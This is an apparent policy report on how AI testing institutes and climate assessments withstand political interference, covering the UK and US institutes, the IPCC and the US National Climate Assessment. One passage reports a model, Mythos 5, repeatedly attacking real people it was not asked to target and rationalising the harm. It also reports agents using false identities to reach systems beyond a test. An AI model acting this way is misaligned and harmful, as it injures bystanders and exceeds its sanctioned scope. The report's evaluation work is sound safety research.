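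The American institute changed its name again in the autumn of 2026, from CAISI to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). President Trump had ordered federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" in place of "artificial intelligence", according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'* (2026). The order defined the new term as the same technologies that federal law already calls artificial intelligence, according to TechRadar's *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new ‘Super Intelligence Force’*. On paper, at least, only the name changed. NIST's web page for the centre, *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, lists the same six duties as before almost word for word, with "SI" for "AI".

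### Two readings of the new names

Americans for Responsible Innovation, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI policy, welcomed Lutnick's announcement. In *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, MacKenzie quoted the group's president, Brad Carson, who saw "the continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name" and took it as a sign of bipartisan support. Carson added that lawmakers now had to give CAISI enough resources and authority to do its job. His group has an incentive to stress that the mission has survived because it wants Congress to fund the institute, but the overlap between the hazards of 2024 and those of 2025 supports his view.

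AI Now, a research institute that is often critical of the technology industry, was more worried about the British change. Its chief AI scientist, Heidy Khlaaf, pointed to the British institute's partnership with the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory and concluded that the government was turning to the use of advanced AI in defence and national security. She welcomed the possibility that the institute would investigate the risks of such use, but feared that "piecemeal or superficial scrutiny", carried out in the name of security, would clear AI systems for military work before they were ready. She also wanted evaluators to be independent of partnerships with industry. The government had announced the new name and an agreement with Anthropic in the same press release, although a unit other than the institute negotiated the agreement.

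Carson and Khlaaf were talking about different institutes, so both could be right. They were also judging announcements, and the institutes' record since then is a better test of what they expected.

### Money, staff and leadership

In November 2026 the American institute, CAISI, was receiving $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting*. Congress had set aside the same amount in 2024, so the new name didn't bring a cut, but the budget also didn't grow as AI models became far more capable and far harder to test. By August 2026 even OpenAI, whose models CAISI exists to test, was asking policymakers to give the institute more money.

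CAISI's leadership has been unstable. The government hired a director in April 2026 and fired him within days. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, and Arvind Raman, the director of NIST, took over as acting head (Bennet, 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*). By early November, CAISI still had no permanent director, and other staff had left.

Two former officials, speaking anonymously, also told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked the centre's staff to report informally to one of its offices. The White House did not answer specific questions about the centre. Critics fear that officials could alter or mute findings to please the technology industry. Others think working closer to the president might bring the centre more prominence and money. Either could be right, but an informal reporting line leaves few documents for an outsider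 to check.

In October 2026 the British government announced an additional £120 million for the AI Security Institute, along with £100 million for a new laboratory to detect and track biological threats, according to AFP's *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. The institute was already the best-funded government AI body in the world, as Bloomberg's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency* noted. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) reports that it has also recruited good technical staff despite paying less than AI companies. The word "security" may have helped the institute win the new money, but ministers announced it after months of break-ins by AI agents, which would have been a strong argument for funding under the old name too.

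### Access to models before release

Neither institute can rely on a legal right to see a model before the public does. The British one depends on the goodwill of AI companies, and Cavanaugh and Camilleri point out that Parliament would have to pass a law to change that. The duties of CAISI, the American one, refer only to voluntary agreements.

In September 2026 the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with British testers until American agencies had reviewed them, which showed how little protection goodwill gives the British institute. Politico first reported the request, and a British official confirmed it to Bloomberg. It came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the president on cybersecurity, according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*. An American official said the government wanted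 to make sure its own systems were secure first.

Anthropic had already withheld Mythos 5.1 from the British institute, saying the model was available only to a set of American organisations. Henry de Zoete, the institute's director, acknowledged in a letter to a parliamentary committee that his staff had not received it, but stressed that they had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release. The institute regained its access 17 days after the White House's request became public, and later tested an early version of GPT-6.2 Astra.

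The renaming had little to do with any of this. The White House was worried about letting foreigners see a powerful hacking tool, and an institute with "security" in its name and ties to British intelligence is, if anything, a more obvious concern. Kyle's new name for the institute could help in the UK without helping in Washington.

American access to new models presumably improved, since the White House wanted its own agencies to see each one first. It is unclear how much of that reviewing CAISI does. The cyber director's office made the request for early access, and in the same month Trump asked the companies to police themselves with the help of outside auditors. Logan Koepke of Upturn, a civil rights group that works on technology, questioned in comments to the Associated Press what role that leaves for government testers.

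### What the institutes published

The British institute's publications support Kyle's promise that its work wouldn't change. In April 2025, two months after the Munich announcement, its researchers published RepliBench, a set of tests of whether an AI agent could copy itself onto other computers without human help. In July it launched the Alignment Project, a fund of about £15 million for research on how to make AI systems do what people intend. Both deal with loss of control, and neither has an obvious connection to fraud or terrorism.

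In August 2026 the institute caught AI agents creating false online identities to get into systems outside a test. Its researchers then examined why Mythos 5, an Anthropic model, had attempted an attack that nobody had asked for. The Indian Express' *UK’s AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people* describes how they gave the model a summary of its work so far, rewritten to make clear that the target was a real person who had nothing to do with the test. The model attacked just as often. Sometimes it agreed that an attack would be harmful and carried on anyway, and when it was wrong about a target, it always mistook a real one for a simulation. The institute called this "motivated reasoning".

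Its work on cyber-attacks gives some idea of whether Khlaaf was right to fear superficial scrutiny. In December 2026 it reported that two OpenAI models had taken over a simulated company network in every run they completed, while an older model had failed every time, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026). The institute spent much of the report on the result's limits. It had switched off the models' safeguards, no human defenders were watching the network, and a configuration error gave the models a better starting position than the testers intended. The National Cyber Security Centre, the government's authority on cybersecurity, helped review the network's design. It told organisations to reassess their risks but warned them not to conclude that AI can reliably break into any well-defended company.

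This work isn't superficial, and it doesn't approve the models for any use. The institute also shared the findings with Prime Minister Andy Burnham before he said it was time to draw a clear line to keep humans in control of AI, according to the Turkish news report *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*, from TRT Haber. A "security" institute's test of hacking skill had become evidence in an argument about loss of control.

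Some research on AI's effects on society also continued after the institute's remit narrowed. The AI Security Institute features a study on its website, published in *Science*, of how chatbots persuade people. It still describes its aim there as making advanced AI "safe, secure and beneficial".

CAISI also remained active, at least until the summer of 2026. NIST's list of AI news includes a research agreement between CAISI and OpenMined, a nonprofit, and another with the General Services Administration, which buys goods and services for the government, to evaluate AI models at the point of purchase. The TRAINS Taskforce had grown to more than ten agencies by May 2026. CAISI evaluated the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro in April and later assessed another Chinese model, GLM-5.2, which came out in June.

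In late 2024 the American and British institutes jointly tested models from Anthropic and OpenAI before their release and published the results. The two evaluations that NIST now highlights are both of Chinese systems. That fits CAISI's duty to assess adversaries' AI, but an assessor can't learn anything from them about the American models that broke into other organisations' computers in 2026.

By August 2026 members of Congress were asking why the centre had suddenly stopped publishing its reports on how safely particular AI systems performed. The Associated Press reported in November that the centre had stopped publishing research, which is a little too broad because guidance kept coming out. In October CAISSI, the National Security Agency and the government's civilian cybersecurity agency issued ten voluntary practices for companies whose AI agents act without instruction and get around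 human controls, according to Executive Gov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), a bulletin from early November, announced a report on a workshop about AI incidents that had drawn more than 400 people.

The subject that Commerce left out of CAISI's duties in 2025 had returned by late 2026, after the summer's break-ins had made it a "demonstrable" risk. But for an assessor, advice on how to respond to an incident is a poor substitute for test results, because it doesn't show how often a given model misbehaves or whether the newest model is worse than the last.

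### Work with other countries

The British institute remains active abroad. Cavanaugh and Camilleri report that several other national institutes, including the American one, use Inspect, the British institute's free software for testing AI models. Burnham proposed at the UN General Assembly in September 2026 that the institute take a leading part in international AI safety, with Britain as an "honest broker" between other countries. The White House's request that companies withhold models became public in the same week, which made the offer less credible.

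Lutnick told the American institute to resist foreign regulation and secure American dominance of international standards, but according to NIST, it has still worked jointly with its British counterpart since the renaming. Technical cooperation seems to have survived considerable political hostility, perhaps because two teams can agree on how to measure a model's behaviour without agreeing on what governments should do about it.

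The network that connects the national institutes also dropped "safety" from its name. It first met in San Francisco in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, and its members now call it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science. The new name describes what the members do and avoids both the British "security" and the American "innovation", so governments that disagree about the purpose of testing can all use it. The network still publishes technical work, including a list of key practices and open questions on measuring AI systems.

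### What survived, what was lost and what outsiders can't see

| | UK institute | US institute |
|---|---|---|
| Stated remit | Excludes bias and free speech; keeps loss of control | "Demonstrable" security risks; new duty to oppose foreign regulation |
| Budget and staff | Additional £120 million announced in October 2026 | $10 million a year; no permanent director from July to at least November 2026 |
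| Access before release | Voluntary; a White House request interrupted it for 17 days | Voluntary; White House wants American agencies to see models first |
| Published work | Detailed test results, including on agents that break rules | Guidance continues; reports on the safety of particular models stopped by August 2026 |
| International role | Supplies software and joint research; offers to lead | Joint research continues alongside opposition to foreign rules |

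In Britain, the change was mostly in name. The institute kept the work that AI assessors most need and has more money for it, but it dropped its commitment to study bias. That is a real loss for people mainly concerned about discrimination, because Kyle sent the subject to programmes that don't have the institute's access to unreleased models.

The American record is harder to sum up because the centre's remit and its work changed in different ways. Carson was right that national-security testing continued in 2025, and for about a year the interagency group grew and evaluations came out. The serious damage came in 2026, when the centre lost two directors and stopped publishing reports on how safely particular models performed. Lutnick hadn't ordered any of that in his statement. Someone judging by the new name alone would have expected the harm a year too early, and the list of duties gave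 no sign of it.

Outsiders can't tell why the American reports stopped, because NIST's website would look the same whether the centre had too few people to finish them, officials judged the results too sensitive to release, or someone in the White House disliked what they showed. Outsiders also can't know how many tests either institute runs and keeps secret. This is a growing problem for the people who write public assessments as the work moves closer to intelligence agencies, because they may have nothing to cite even when a government understands a new model's risks very well.

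## Choosing sponsors, money and authors: how the IPCC outlasted hostile governments

The United States government could rename and reshape its own AI testing institute at will. It could not do this to the IPCC, which belongs to 195 governments, so the panel's American opponents have used other methods. Since 1996 they have accused an author of tampering with the evidence, asked for a second opinion, helped to replace the chair and stopped funding it. After every episode before 2025, the IPCC published another full assessment.

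Anyone choosing sponsors and authors for an AI assessment can learn from how the IPCC outlasted hostile governments, and from the drawback of its approach. Although no single government can close the IPCC, a few can still block a decision, and since 2024 it has failed six times to agree when its next main reports will appear.

### The 1996 attack on Ben Santer

In November 1995, delegates from nearly 100 countries met in Madrid to approve the summary of the IPCC's second volume on the physical science. Saudi Arabia and Kuwait fought the wording, but the delegates agreed that the evidence suggested "a discernible human influence" on the climate. The IPCC had never made so strong a claim before, as Harvey and Schonhardt note in *The IPCC said humans cause climate change* (2026).

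Ben Santer, a climate scientist at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, led the writing of the chapter behind that sentence. After the Madrid meeting, he revised the chapter to answer reviewers' comments and to match the summary. When the volume came out in June 1996, the Global Climate Coalition, an industry lobby group, accused him of "scientific cleansing". Frederick Seitz, a physicist and former president of the US National Academy of Sciences, wrote in the *Wall Street Journal* that he had never seen a "more disturbing corruption of the peer-review process".

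Seitz was right that the text had changed. Santer had removed several sentences about uncertainty, including one that said no study had yet shown clear evidence that greenhouse gases were the cause. But the published chapter still discussed uncertainty at length. The IPCC's rules also allowed authors to make such changes, though the procedure for making them was vague. Santer and about 40 colleagues replied in the same newspaper, and the IPCC's leaders confirmed that he had done what delegates at the Madrid session wanted.

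At the climate treaty's conference in Geneva that July, Timothy Wirth, who led the American delegation, rejected the allegations and accepted the report's findings. His government had helped approve the summary line by line, so calling it a fraud would have meant admitting that American officials had gone along with it. Most ministers endorsed the assessment over the objections of oil exporters, and the following year they agreed the Kyoto Protocol.

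Santer had to defend his reputation for years. In 1999 the IPCC added review editors, who check that authors have dealt properly with reviewers' comments. AI assessment writers also revise their text until shortly before publication, and a public record of what they changed and why would make them much easier to defend.

### The Bush administration, 2001 and 2002

Governments finished approving the next physical science summary in Shanghai on 20 January 2001, the day George W. Bush became president. His officials had not negotiated it and felt no obligation to defend it. In March Bush rejected the Kyoto Protocol. In May the White House asked the National Academy of Sciences where climate science was most and least certain, and whether the IPCC's summary differed in substance from the chapters it summarized.

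The Academy's research council appointed a committee of eleven scientists, including Richard Lindzen of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, one of the IPCC's best-known critics. The committee answered within about a month. It found that the IPCC had accurately reflected what scientists thought when it concluded that greenhouse gases had probably caused most of the warming of the previous 50 years. Its one criticism was that the summary contained less about uncertainty and more about the reasons for concern than the chapters did.

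The White House had chosen the Academy to review the IPCC's findings, so it could not easily dismiss the Academy's conclusions, but it could ignore them. In June Bush cited the Academy's remarks on uncertainty while repeating his refusal to join Kyoto. The review protected the IPCC's findings but did not change American policy, and an assessor probably cannot expect more than that from such a review.

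The administration also wanted a different chair. Robert Watson, an atmospheric chemist at the World Bank, had led the IPCC since 1997 and spoke bluntly about the need to cut emissions. In a February 2001 memo to the White House, the oil company ExxonMobil asked whether Watson could be "replaced now at the request of the U.S." An environmental group obtained the memo and published it in April 2002, shortly before governments voted on the chair. The United States backed Rajendra Pachauri, an Indian engineer and economist, who beat Watson by 76 votes to 49.

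It is hard to tell how much the memo mattered. Many developing countries wanted the panel to have its first chair from a developing country, and they had the votes to get one without ExxonMobil's help. Either way, the IPCC's findings became firmer under Pachauri. In 2007, it raised the probability that people had caused most of the recent warming from more than 66% to more than 90%, and it called the warming itself "unequivocal", as The Japan Times recalled. The chair runs meetings and speaks for the panel, but hundreds of authors write the volumes, so a government that wanted different findings would have had to replace them too.

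### Scandal, a House vote and the first American cut

In November 2009 hackers published stolen emails from climate scientists at the University of East Anglia. Several inquiries found no fraud but criticised the scientists' lack of openness. Two months later the IPCC admitted that its 2007 report had wrongly claimed that Himalayan glaciers could vanish by 2035. The UN and the IPCC asked the InterAcademy Council, a body of national science academies, for an outside review. IISD noted that governments put the council's report on the agenda of their October 2010 session in South Korea. The reviewers thought the process had worked well overall but needed stronger management. By the end of 2011 the IPCC had an executive committee, a conflict-of-interest policy and a procedure for correcting errors.

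The scandal encouraged opponents in Congress. In February 2011 the House of Representatives, which Republicans had just won, voted 244 to 179 to ban American payments to the IPCC. The Senate never agreed, and President Obama's administration kept paying. An IPCC (2025) budget paper that lists every contribution since 1989 shows no clear effect of the vote. The United States paid between 1.86 and 2.06 million Swiss francs (CHF) every year from 2010 to 2016.

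The first Trump administration stopped funding the IPCC, and the United States, which had supplied 45% of contributions in 2016, paid nothing in 2017. The other contributors raised their payments from CHF 2.4 million to CHF 4.6 million, so total income rose slightly. About two-thirds of the increase came from Britain, Norway, Sweden and Switzerland, although part of the British sum was a pledge for the next two years. American payments resumed in 2018 at a much lower level and did not pass CHF 1 million again until 2021.

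### The American exit of 2025 and 2026

In February 2025 the second Trump administration kept its officials away from an IPCC session in Hangzhou, China. Scientists disagreed about whether the panel would survive. Benjamin Horton, director of the Earth Observatory of Singapore, told The Japan Times, "Without the U.S., the IPCC fails." Detlef van Vuuren, a Dutch climate researcher and past IPCC contributor, expected the panel to survive.

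It was the first session the United States had missed since 1988, according to Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (2026) on the American exit. NASA ended the contract of the support staff for the working group on limiting emissions. It also abolished the post of its chief scientist, Katherine Calvin, who co-chaired the group. The US government nominated no authors for the next assessment, and on 7 January 2026 a White House memorandum listed the IPCC among 66 international bodies that the United States would leave. The IPCC has no procedure for leaving, since any member of the UN or the World Meteorological Organization may take part. A government leaves by no longer attending sessions, nominating authors or contributing money.

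No other government appears to have followed. IISD's Earth Negotiations Bulletin (2025) counted 89 member countries at the October 2025 session in Lima. In March 2026, two months after the memorandum, it counted 106 in Bangkok (Earth Negotiations Bulletin, 2026).

American scientists still take part, because universities now nominate them and help to pay for their travel. Of the 664 authors working on the next three volumes, 55 (about 8%) work at American institutions, compared with 18% of all authors in the past. The US government's actions explain only part of this drop. Every rich country's share was likely to shrink, because more than half of the new authors come from developing countries or economies in transition, which is a first for the IPCC according to Climate Analytics (2025), a research institute.

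The administration had far more power over employees than over volunteers. It barred about ten support staff from IPCC work on 14 February 2025, according to Carbon Brief's *IPCC report timeline still undecided after 'most difficult' meeting in China*, but it could not dismiss a university professor who writes a chapter unpaid. Its power over scientists at federal agencies fell between these two cases. Pamela McElwee of Rutgers University told Harvey and Schonhardt that the number willing to be nominated "dropped precipitously".

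The working group carried on partly because its other co-chair is Malaysian and it has a second support office in Malaysia. Australia, New Zealand, Norway and Sweden helped pay for that office, as did the United States, with money it had given in 2023 and 2024 under President Biden. The International AI Safety Report's split secretariat offers some of the same protection, but a British minister could still reassign the British half as quickly as NASA dropped its staff.

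### Who pays, and how long the money will last

Governments and organisations paid CHF 177.2 million into the IPCC's general trust fund between 1989 and June 2025. The United States gave CHF 53.4 million of this, or 30%. Ekonomim's *İklim krizinin bilimsel hafızasını tutan IPCC, finansman kriziyle karşı karşıya* puts American payments under Biden at about $1.7 million a year. The IPCC's figures for 2021 to 2024 average CHF 1.38 million a year, which is also about $1.7 million at $1.25 to the franc. Carbon Brief seems to have used that rate to convert the American total to $67 million.

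The IPCC spends little for such an influential body. Its authors are unpaid, and most of its fund pays for people from developing countries to attend meetings. In 2025 it spent CHF 6.9 million in total, less than the $10 million a year that Congress gives the American AI testing institute.

| Contributions, CHF million | United States | All others | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 1.96 | 2.42 | 4.38 |
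| 2017 | 0 | 4.62 | 4.62 |
| 2023 | 1.35 | 7.46 | 8.81 |
| 2024 | 1.45 | 3.84 | 5.29 |
| 2025 | 0 (first half) | about 3.8 | about 3.8 |

Figures for single years can mislead, because the IPCC often records a multi-year pledge in the year a government makes it. The other contributors nearly doubled their payments when the United States cut its funding in 2017, but when it did so again in 2025 they gave about as much as in 2024, and nobody filled the gap. Their payments had already halved in 2024, while the United States was still paying, mostly because the European Union's recorded contribution fell from CHF 3.1 million to less than CHF 40,000.

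The IPCC received CHF 3.8 million in 2025 and ran a deficit of CHF 3.1 million, which reduced its reserves from CHF 17.8 million to CHF 14.7 million. If the United States had paid its usual CHF 1.4 million, the deficit would still have been about CHF 1.7 million, so the American exit explains less than half of it.

In a fundraising paper, the IPCC (2026) projected that with normal spending and contributions that stay at the 2025 level, its reserves would fall below CHF 5 million in the second half of 2027 and run out by the end of 2028. The IPCC would need that CHF 5 million to close in an orderly way. To keep it in reserve and finish the current cycle as planned, the IPCC needs CHF 5.8 million a year, 52% more than it received in 2025.

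The IPCC could also survive on its current income. The secretariat calculated that reserves would recover to CHF 12.5 million by 2029 if every meeting from 2027 onwards took place online and nobody edited, translated or printed the reports. Those cuts would harm the people its fund exists to help. Delegates with poor internet connections would struggle to follow the talks, and readers would have to read the reports in English. Richard Klein, a scientist who has worked with the IPCC since 1994, expected the shortage of money to put more pressure on unpaid authors and reduce the number of experts from developing countries.

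The IPCC's deputy secretary, Ermira Fida, told delegates in Bonn that the panel had received only 19% of its approved 2026 budget by June of that year, according to PINA, a Pacific news agency.

At the start of 2025, the IPCC's reserves could have covered about two and a half years of spending. An AI assessment funded by annual grants would have had to shrink or stop within months of losing its largest donor. A reserve would probably do more to help an assessment survive than ministers' statements of support. So would multi-year pledges from more than one government.

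### Why the IPCC survived

People who know the IPCC give different reasons for its survival, and the episodes do not support them equally.

| Explanation | Episodes in favour | Episodes against |
|---|---|---|
| Governments had approved the text and could not easily disown it | Santer, 1996 | White House request, 2001; US refusal to endorse the 1.5°C summary, 2018; US exit, 2025–26 |
| No single state could close it | House vote, 2011; US cut, 2017; US exit, 2025–26 | None so far, though a minority has blocked the dates since 2024 |
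| Authors were unpaid volunteers from many countries | Santer, 1996; new chair, 2002; US exit, 2025–26 | Fewer federal scientists willing to serve, 2025 |
| A treaty process needed the reports | Geneva conference, 1996; treaty payments after 2017 | Dispute over dates, 2024–26 |

Michael Oppenheimer of Princeton University, a long-time IPCC author, favours the first explanation. He told Harvey and Schonhardt that the IPCC had won "the trust of governments — all governments", who could then negotiate on the basis of its science. This explanation fits 1996 well, when Wirth defended a summary that his own colleagues had approved, but it fits later episodes badly. Bush doubted a text that President Clinton's delegates had accepted a few months earlier, and President Trump, who calls climate change a hoax, has lost nothing politically by disowning reports that earlier administrations approved.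 Approval seems to commit the officials who gave it and the government they serve, but not opponents who win the next election by attacking that government.

The second explanation holds up best, because it does not depend on anyone's good faith. In 2011 and 2017, opponents in Washington targeted the American contribution, the part of the IPCC they controlled, and the rest of the organization kept working. Even in 2002, when the United States got the chair it wanted, it needed the votes of dozens of other governments.

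Volunteer authors also helped, mainly by limiting what a hostile government could do after it had taken away money and staff. In October 2026, when governments again failed to settle the dates, nearly 120 authors signed an open letter promising to carry on, according to a Climate Home News report cited in UA.News' *IPCC scientists will continue work on reports despite deadlock*. But unpaid authors still need employers who give them time for the work and someone to pay for their travel.

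The UN climate treaty body has given the IPCC CHF 12.5 million since 1989, almost as much as the European Union has. Chiang reports in *Concerns over proposed elimination of UNFCCC contribution to IPCC* that in 2017 the treaty's secretariat proposed ending its annual payment, and that developing countries objected. The payments continued, at about CHF 280,000 a year in 2018 and 2019.

The IPCC may also have lasted because its opponents did not try very hard to undermine it before 2025. The Bush administration stayed in and kept sending delegates, who could argue over every sentence of a summary. It would have lost that influence by leaving. The funding cut of 2017 lasted a year, and American officials continued to attend. The IPCC has therefore never completed an assessment without the United States, and the current cycle will be the first real test of whether it can.

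AI assessors can copy two of these protections fairly easily, by spreading the funding across several governments and by recruiting authors whom no single government employs. They cannot yet copy the other two, because governments do not approve either of the international AI reports and no AI treaty depends on them.

### The deadlock over dates

The treaty link that helped the IPCC in 1996 has since caused its worst internal dispute. Under the Paris Agreement, governments review their collective progress every five years in a "global stocktake", which is meant to guide their next climate targets. The second stocktake ends in November 2028 at COP33, that year's UN climate conference. Whoever sets the publication date of the IPCC's Seventh Assessment therefore controls whether the stocktake can use it.

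Governments failed to agree on the dates in Istanbul and Sofia in 2024, in Hangzhou and Lima in 2025, and in Bangkok in March 2026. The sixth attempt was in Addis Ababa from 12 to 16 October 2026. *Suspended 65th session of the IPCC to resume in December* (Bomzan, 2026) reports that delegates there cut seven proposals to four.

| Volumes ready before COP33 | Physical science | Impacts and adaptation | Limiting emissions |
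|---|---|---|---|
| All three | April 2028 | July 2028 | October 2028 |
| All three | May 2028 | July 2028 | September 2028 |
| Two | May 2028 | September 2028 | February 2029 |
| One | May 2028 | April 2029 | July 2029 |

All sides accepted spring 2028 for the physical science volume. They disagreed about the volumes on impacts and on limiting emissions, which bear more directly on what governments should do and who should pay.

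European countries, small island states, the least developed countries and many Latin American governments wanted all three reports before COP33. Saudi Arabia, India, Russia, Iran, Iraq, Algeria, Syria and Belarus wanted the last two in 2029, according to Down To Earth's *IPCC fails to agree on climate science report timeline for sixth time* (2026). Kenya also asked for more time. China backed Kenya a month later at the UN climate conference in Turkey, according to Europa Press' *El IPCC sigue sin acordar el calendario de trabajo*, citing Bloomberg.

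Those who wanted later dates mostly appealed to fairness. The IPCC chose its authors only in August 2025, which leaves them less than three years to finish by mid-2028. Saudi Arabia complained of overlapping reviews and closely spaced approval sessions, which governments with few officials cannot handle. India said it was concerned about "meaningful participation" by scientists from developing countries, and that the IPCC should not arrange its work around one political process. It also pointed out that the technical phase of the stocktake ends in June 2028, so even the faster schedules being considered would deliver two of the three volumes too late for it. Antigua and Barbuda had proposed finishing all three by April 2028, but that schedule was not among the final four options.

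The governments with the fewest officials mostly wanted the faster schedule, even though a hurried review would hurt their delegations first. The chair of the least developed countries' group, Adao Soares Barbosa, called delay "a betrayal to vulnerable developing countries". Zambia thought the IPCC could meet the deadline and protect participation if it avoided overlapping reviews and gave more support, and Guinea, Tanzania and the Democratic Republic of Congo took similar positions, according to Asianet Newsable (2026).

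Bart van den Hurk, a co-chair of the working group on impacts, has said he suspects deliberate delay, according to ANP's *IPCC bereikt akkoord over budget voor 2027*. *Weltklimarat kann weiterarbeiten*, a report by the German news agency dpa-AFX, accuses Saudi Arabia, Russia, India and China of the same, and notes that all four produce a lot of oil, gas or coal. Motives are hard to prove, and Kenya, which produces hardly any of these fuels, does not fit this explanation. Concern for fairness and the wish to keep a report on cutting emissions out of the stocktake probably both played a part, to different degrees for different governments.

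To make participation fairer, delegates discussed paying for two representatives from each developing country instead of one, which the secretariat expected to raise the cost of finishing the cycle by up to a quarter. The proposal failed along with the others because the session agreed on neither dates nor a budget. Mediafax's *Reuniunea mondială privind încălzirea globală, suspendată pe termen nedeterminat* reports that Tina Stege, the Marshall Islands' climate envoy, complained that opponents had rejected every proposal, including those on participation.

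The session overran, and delegates from small islands and poor countries had to catch their flights home. Jim Skea, the IPCC's chair, then suspended the session and called the outcome a "profound disappointment", according to Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (2026) on the meeting.

The deadlock began in January 2024, while the United States was still attending, so the American absence did not start it, but it may have made a compromise harder to find. Sue Biniaz, a former American climate negotiator, told Carbon Brief that her country had often acted as a "broker" in the treaty talks, and it may have played the same role in the IPCC.

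The frustrated majority could not use money as leverage either. The eight governments that wanted two volumes in 2029 have paid about CHF 317,000 into the trust fund since 1989, less than 0.2% of the total, and the IPCC's list shows no payment from India. Under consensus, a government that pays nothing can block a decision as easily as one that pays millions. This protected the IPCC from the United States, its largest donor, but now also shields governments that want to slow its work.

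### The December deal

Without a budget, the IPCC would have lost its authority to spend at the end of 2026. Governments met again online from 1 December. Early on 4 December they agreed a budget for 2027 and postponed talks on the AR7 timeline to their next session, in Singapore in March 2027, according to Carbon Brief's *IPCC 'agrees' 2027 budget, but defers AR7 timeline talks* (2026). Skea saw "encouraging signals of IPCC's resilience". Robert Vautard, a co-chair of the physical science working group, told the newspaper *Le Figaro* that the IPCC's announcement was optimistic and even "misleading", because work would continue only "under very difficult conditions".

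Vautard's doubts seem justified. UA.News' *Grupa klimatyczna ONZ odroczyła finansowanie kluczowych spotkań*, citing Climate Home News, reports that governments left some meetings that authors need for the main volumes without funding until the dates are settled. Drafting continues, and in Singapore governments will consider a special report on cities, the first product of the cycle. But Skea said in April that the IPCC could publish all three volumes by the end of 2028 only if governments settled the dates before the end of 2026. If he was right, those who wanted at least one volume after the stocktake have already got their way, because under consensus they only had to keep disagreeing until the deadline passed.

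An AI assessment can avoid this problem if its founders fix the publication dates at the start or let the chair set them. The UN General Assembly required its AI panel to report annually, so a government that dislikes a coming report cannot postpone it by refusing to agree on a timetable. That government would have to persuade the Assembly to change the panel's terms, perhaps when the panel's future comes up for discussion after September 2027.

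## Securing a legal mandate: political interference with the US National Climate Assessment

Governments can delay an IPCC report by refusing to agree on its dates. The US National Climate Assessment (NCA) has a legal deadline instead, and supporters of AI testing institutes have asked for laws, hoping for similar protection. The NCA law has forced reluctant presidents to produce assessments, but it hasn't stopped them from ignoring a finished assessment, dismissing the people writing the next one, or choosing opponents of climate science to replace them.

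### What Congress required in 1990 and what it left open

The Global Change Research Act requires a council of federal officials to send the president and Congress an assessment at least every four years. The assessment must evaluate the findings of the US Global Change Research Program and discuss their uncertainties. It must also analyse the effects of global change on farming, human health and other areas, and project major trends for the next 25 to 100 years. Former leaders of the programme quote the clause in full in their comment for Climate.us.

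These requirements limit what a hostile government can leave out. A report that covered only past weather would break the law. But Congress did not specify which emissions scenarios the projections should use, so officials could choose only the mildest ones and still claim to have complied.

Congress did not specify who should write the text either. For the sixth edition (NCA6), the programme planned to rely on unpaid volunteers and to let only people from outside the federal government lead chapters, according to NOAA's *Availability for Public Comment on NCA6 Draft Prospectus* (2024), the official call for authors. Officials made those rules themselves and could drop them. President Clinton even disbanded the committee that the Act put in charge and gave its work to another committee during a reorganisation, according to the Congressional Research Service.

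The Act is stricter about the programme's research plan than about the assessment. The National Academies must evaluate the plan, and the public must have at least 60 days to comment on it. Congress set neither condition for the assessment. Its peer review depends mostly on rules that the White House budget office issued in 2004 for "highly influential" scientific assessments. These rules require an agency to find independent reviewers and answer their criticisms in writing. NCICS's *NCA5 HISA Implementation*, a document on how the fifth edition (NCA5) met the rules, lists about 500 authors, 41 review editors and 18 peer reviewers. But the budget office wrote that its rules give nobody a right to sue, so a government that skips the review may face no legal penalty.

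The Act sets no penalty for a missed deadline, and governments of both parties have missed it. The third edition came out five years after the second, and the fifth five years after the second volume of the fourth. Sources give two due dates for NCA6. The Congressional Research Service gives 2027, four years after NCA5, while *Trump Administration Moves to Amend National Climate Study* (Pacenza, Stoll and Chernila, 2026) and Eos, the magazine of the American Geophysical Union, give 2028. Both are probably right, since 2027 is the legal deadline and 2028 was the programme's own target. Under the 2024 schedule, the public would still have been commenting on a draft in early 2027, so even President Biden's officials, who wanted the report, apparently expected to deliver it late.

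### Lawsuits and silence under George W. Bush

The first attack on the assessment was a lawsuit. In October 2000 the Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, and several members of Congress sued, accusing officials of breaking the rules for preparing the first edition. George W. Bush became president before the case could progress. The plaintiffs dropped it in 2001, after the White House science office stated that the assessment did not represent official government policy.

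The think tank sued again in 2003 under the Information Quality Act, a law on the accuracy of information that federal agencies publish. That case also ended in a deal. The government added a note to the assessment's website saying that the report had not been checked against the science office's guidelines under that law. The office wrote those guidelines after the report came out. No judge ever found an error in the assessment. The plaintiffs got two official disclaimers because the government had little wish to defend the report.

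Officials then stopped using the first assessment. Rick Piltz, who worked in the programme's coordinating office, resigned in March 2005 and described how they had removed almost every reference to it from the programme's plans. He also gave the *New York Times* documents that showed Philip Cooney, a White House official and former oil industry lobbyist, editing climate reports to make the science sound less certain. Cooney resigned days after the story appeared. Ignoring the assessment did not break the 1990 Act, which only obliges the government to produce one.

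The second edition was due in 2004, but the administration decided to publish 21 reports on separate topics instead. The Center for Biological Diversity, an environmental group, sued with two others, and in August 2007 a federal judge in California ordered the government to produce a proper assessment by the end of the following May. The government met the deadline, mostly by summarising work that scientists had already published. The court order had forced an unwilling government to produce a report, though officials still didn't have to care whether anyone used it. The programme doesn't count that document among its five national assessments, and the edition it counts as the second came out in 2009, under President Obama.

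### A holiday release and a late change of leadership

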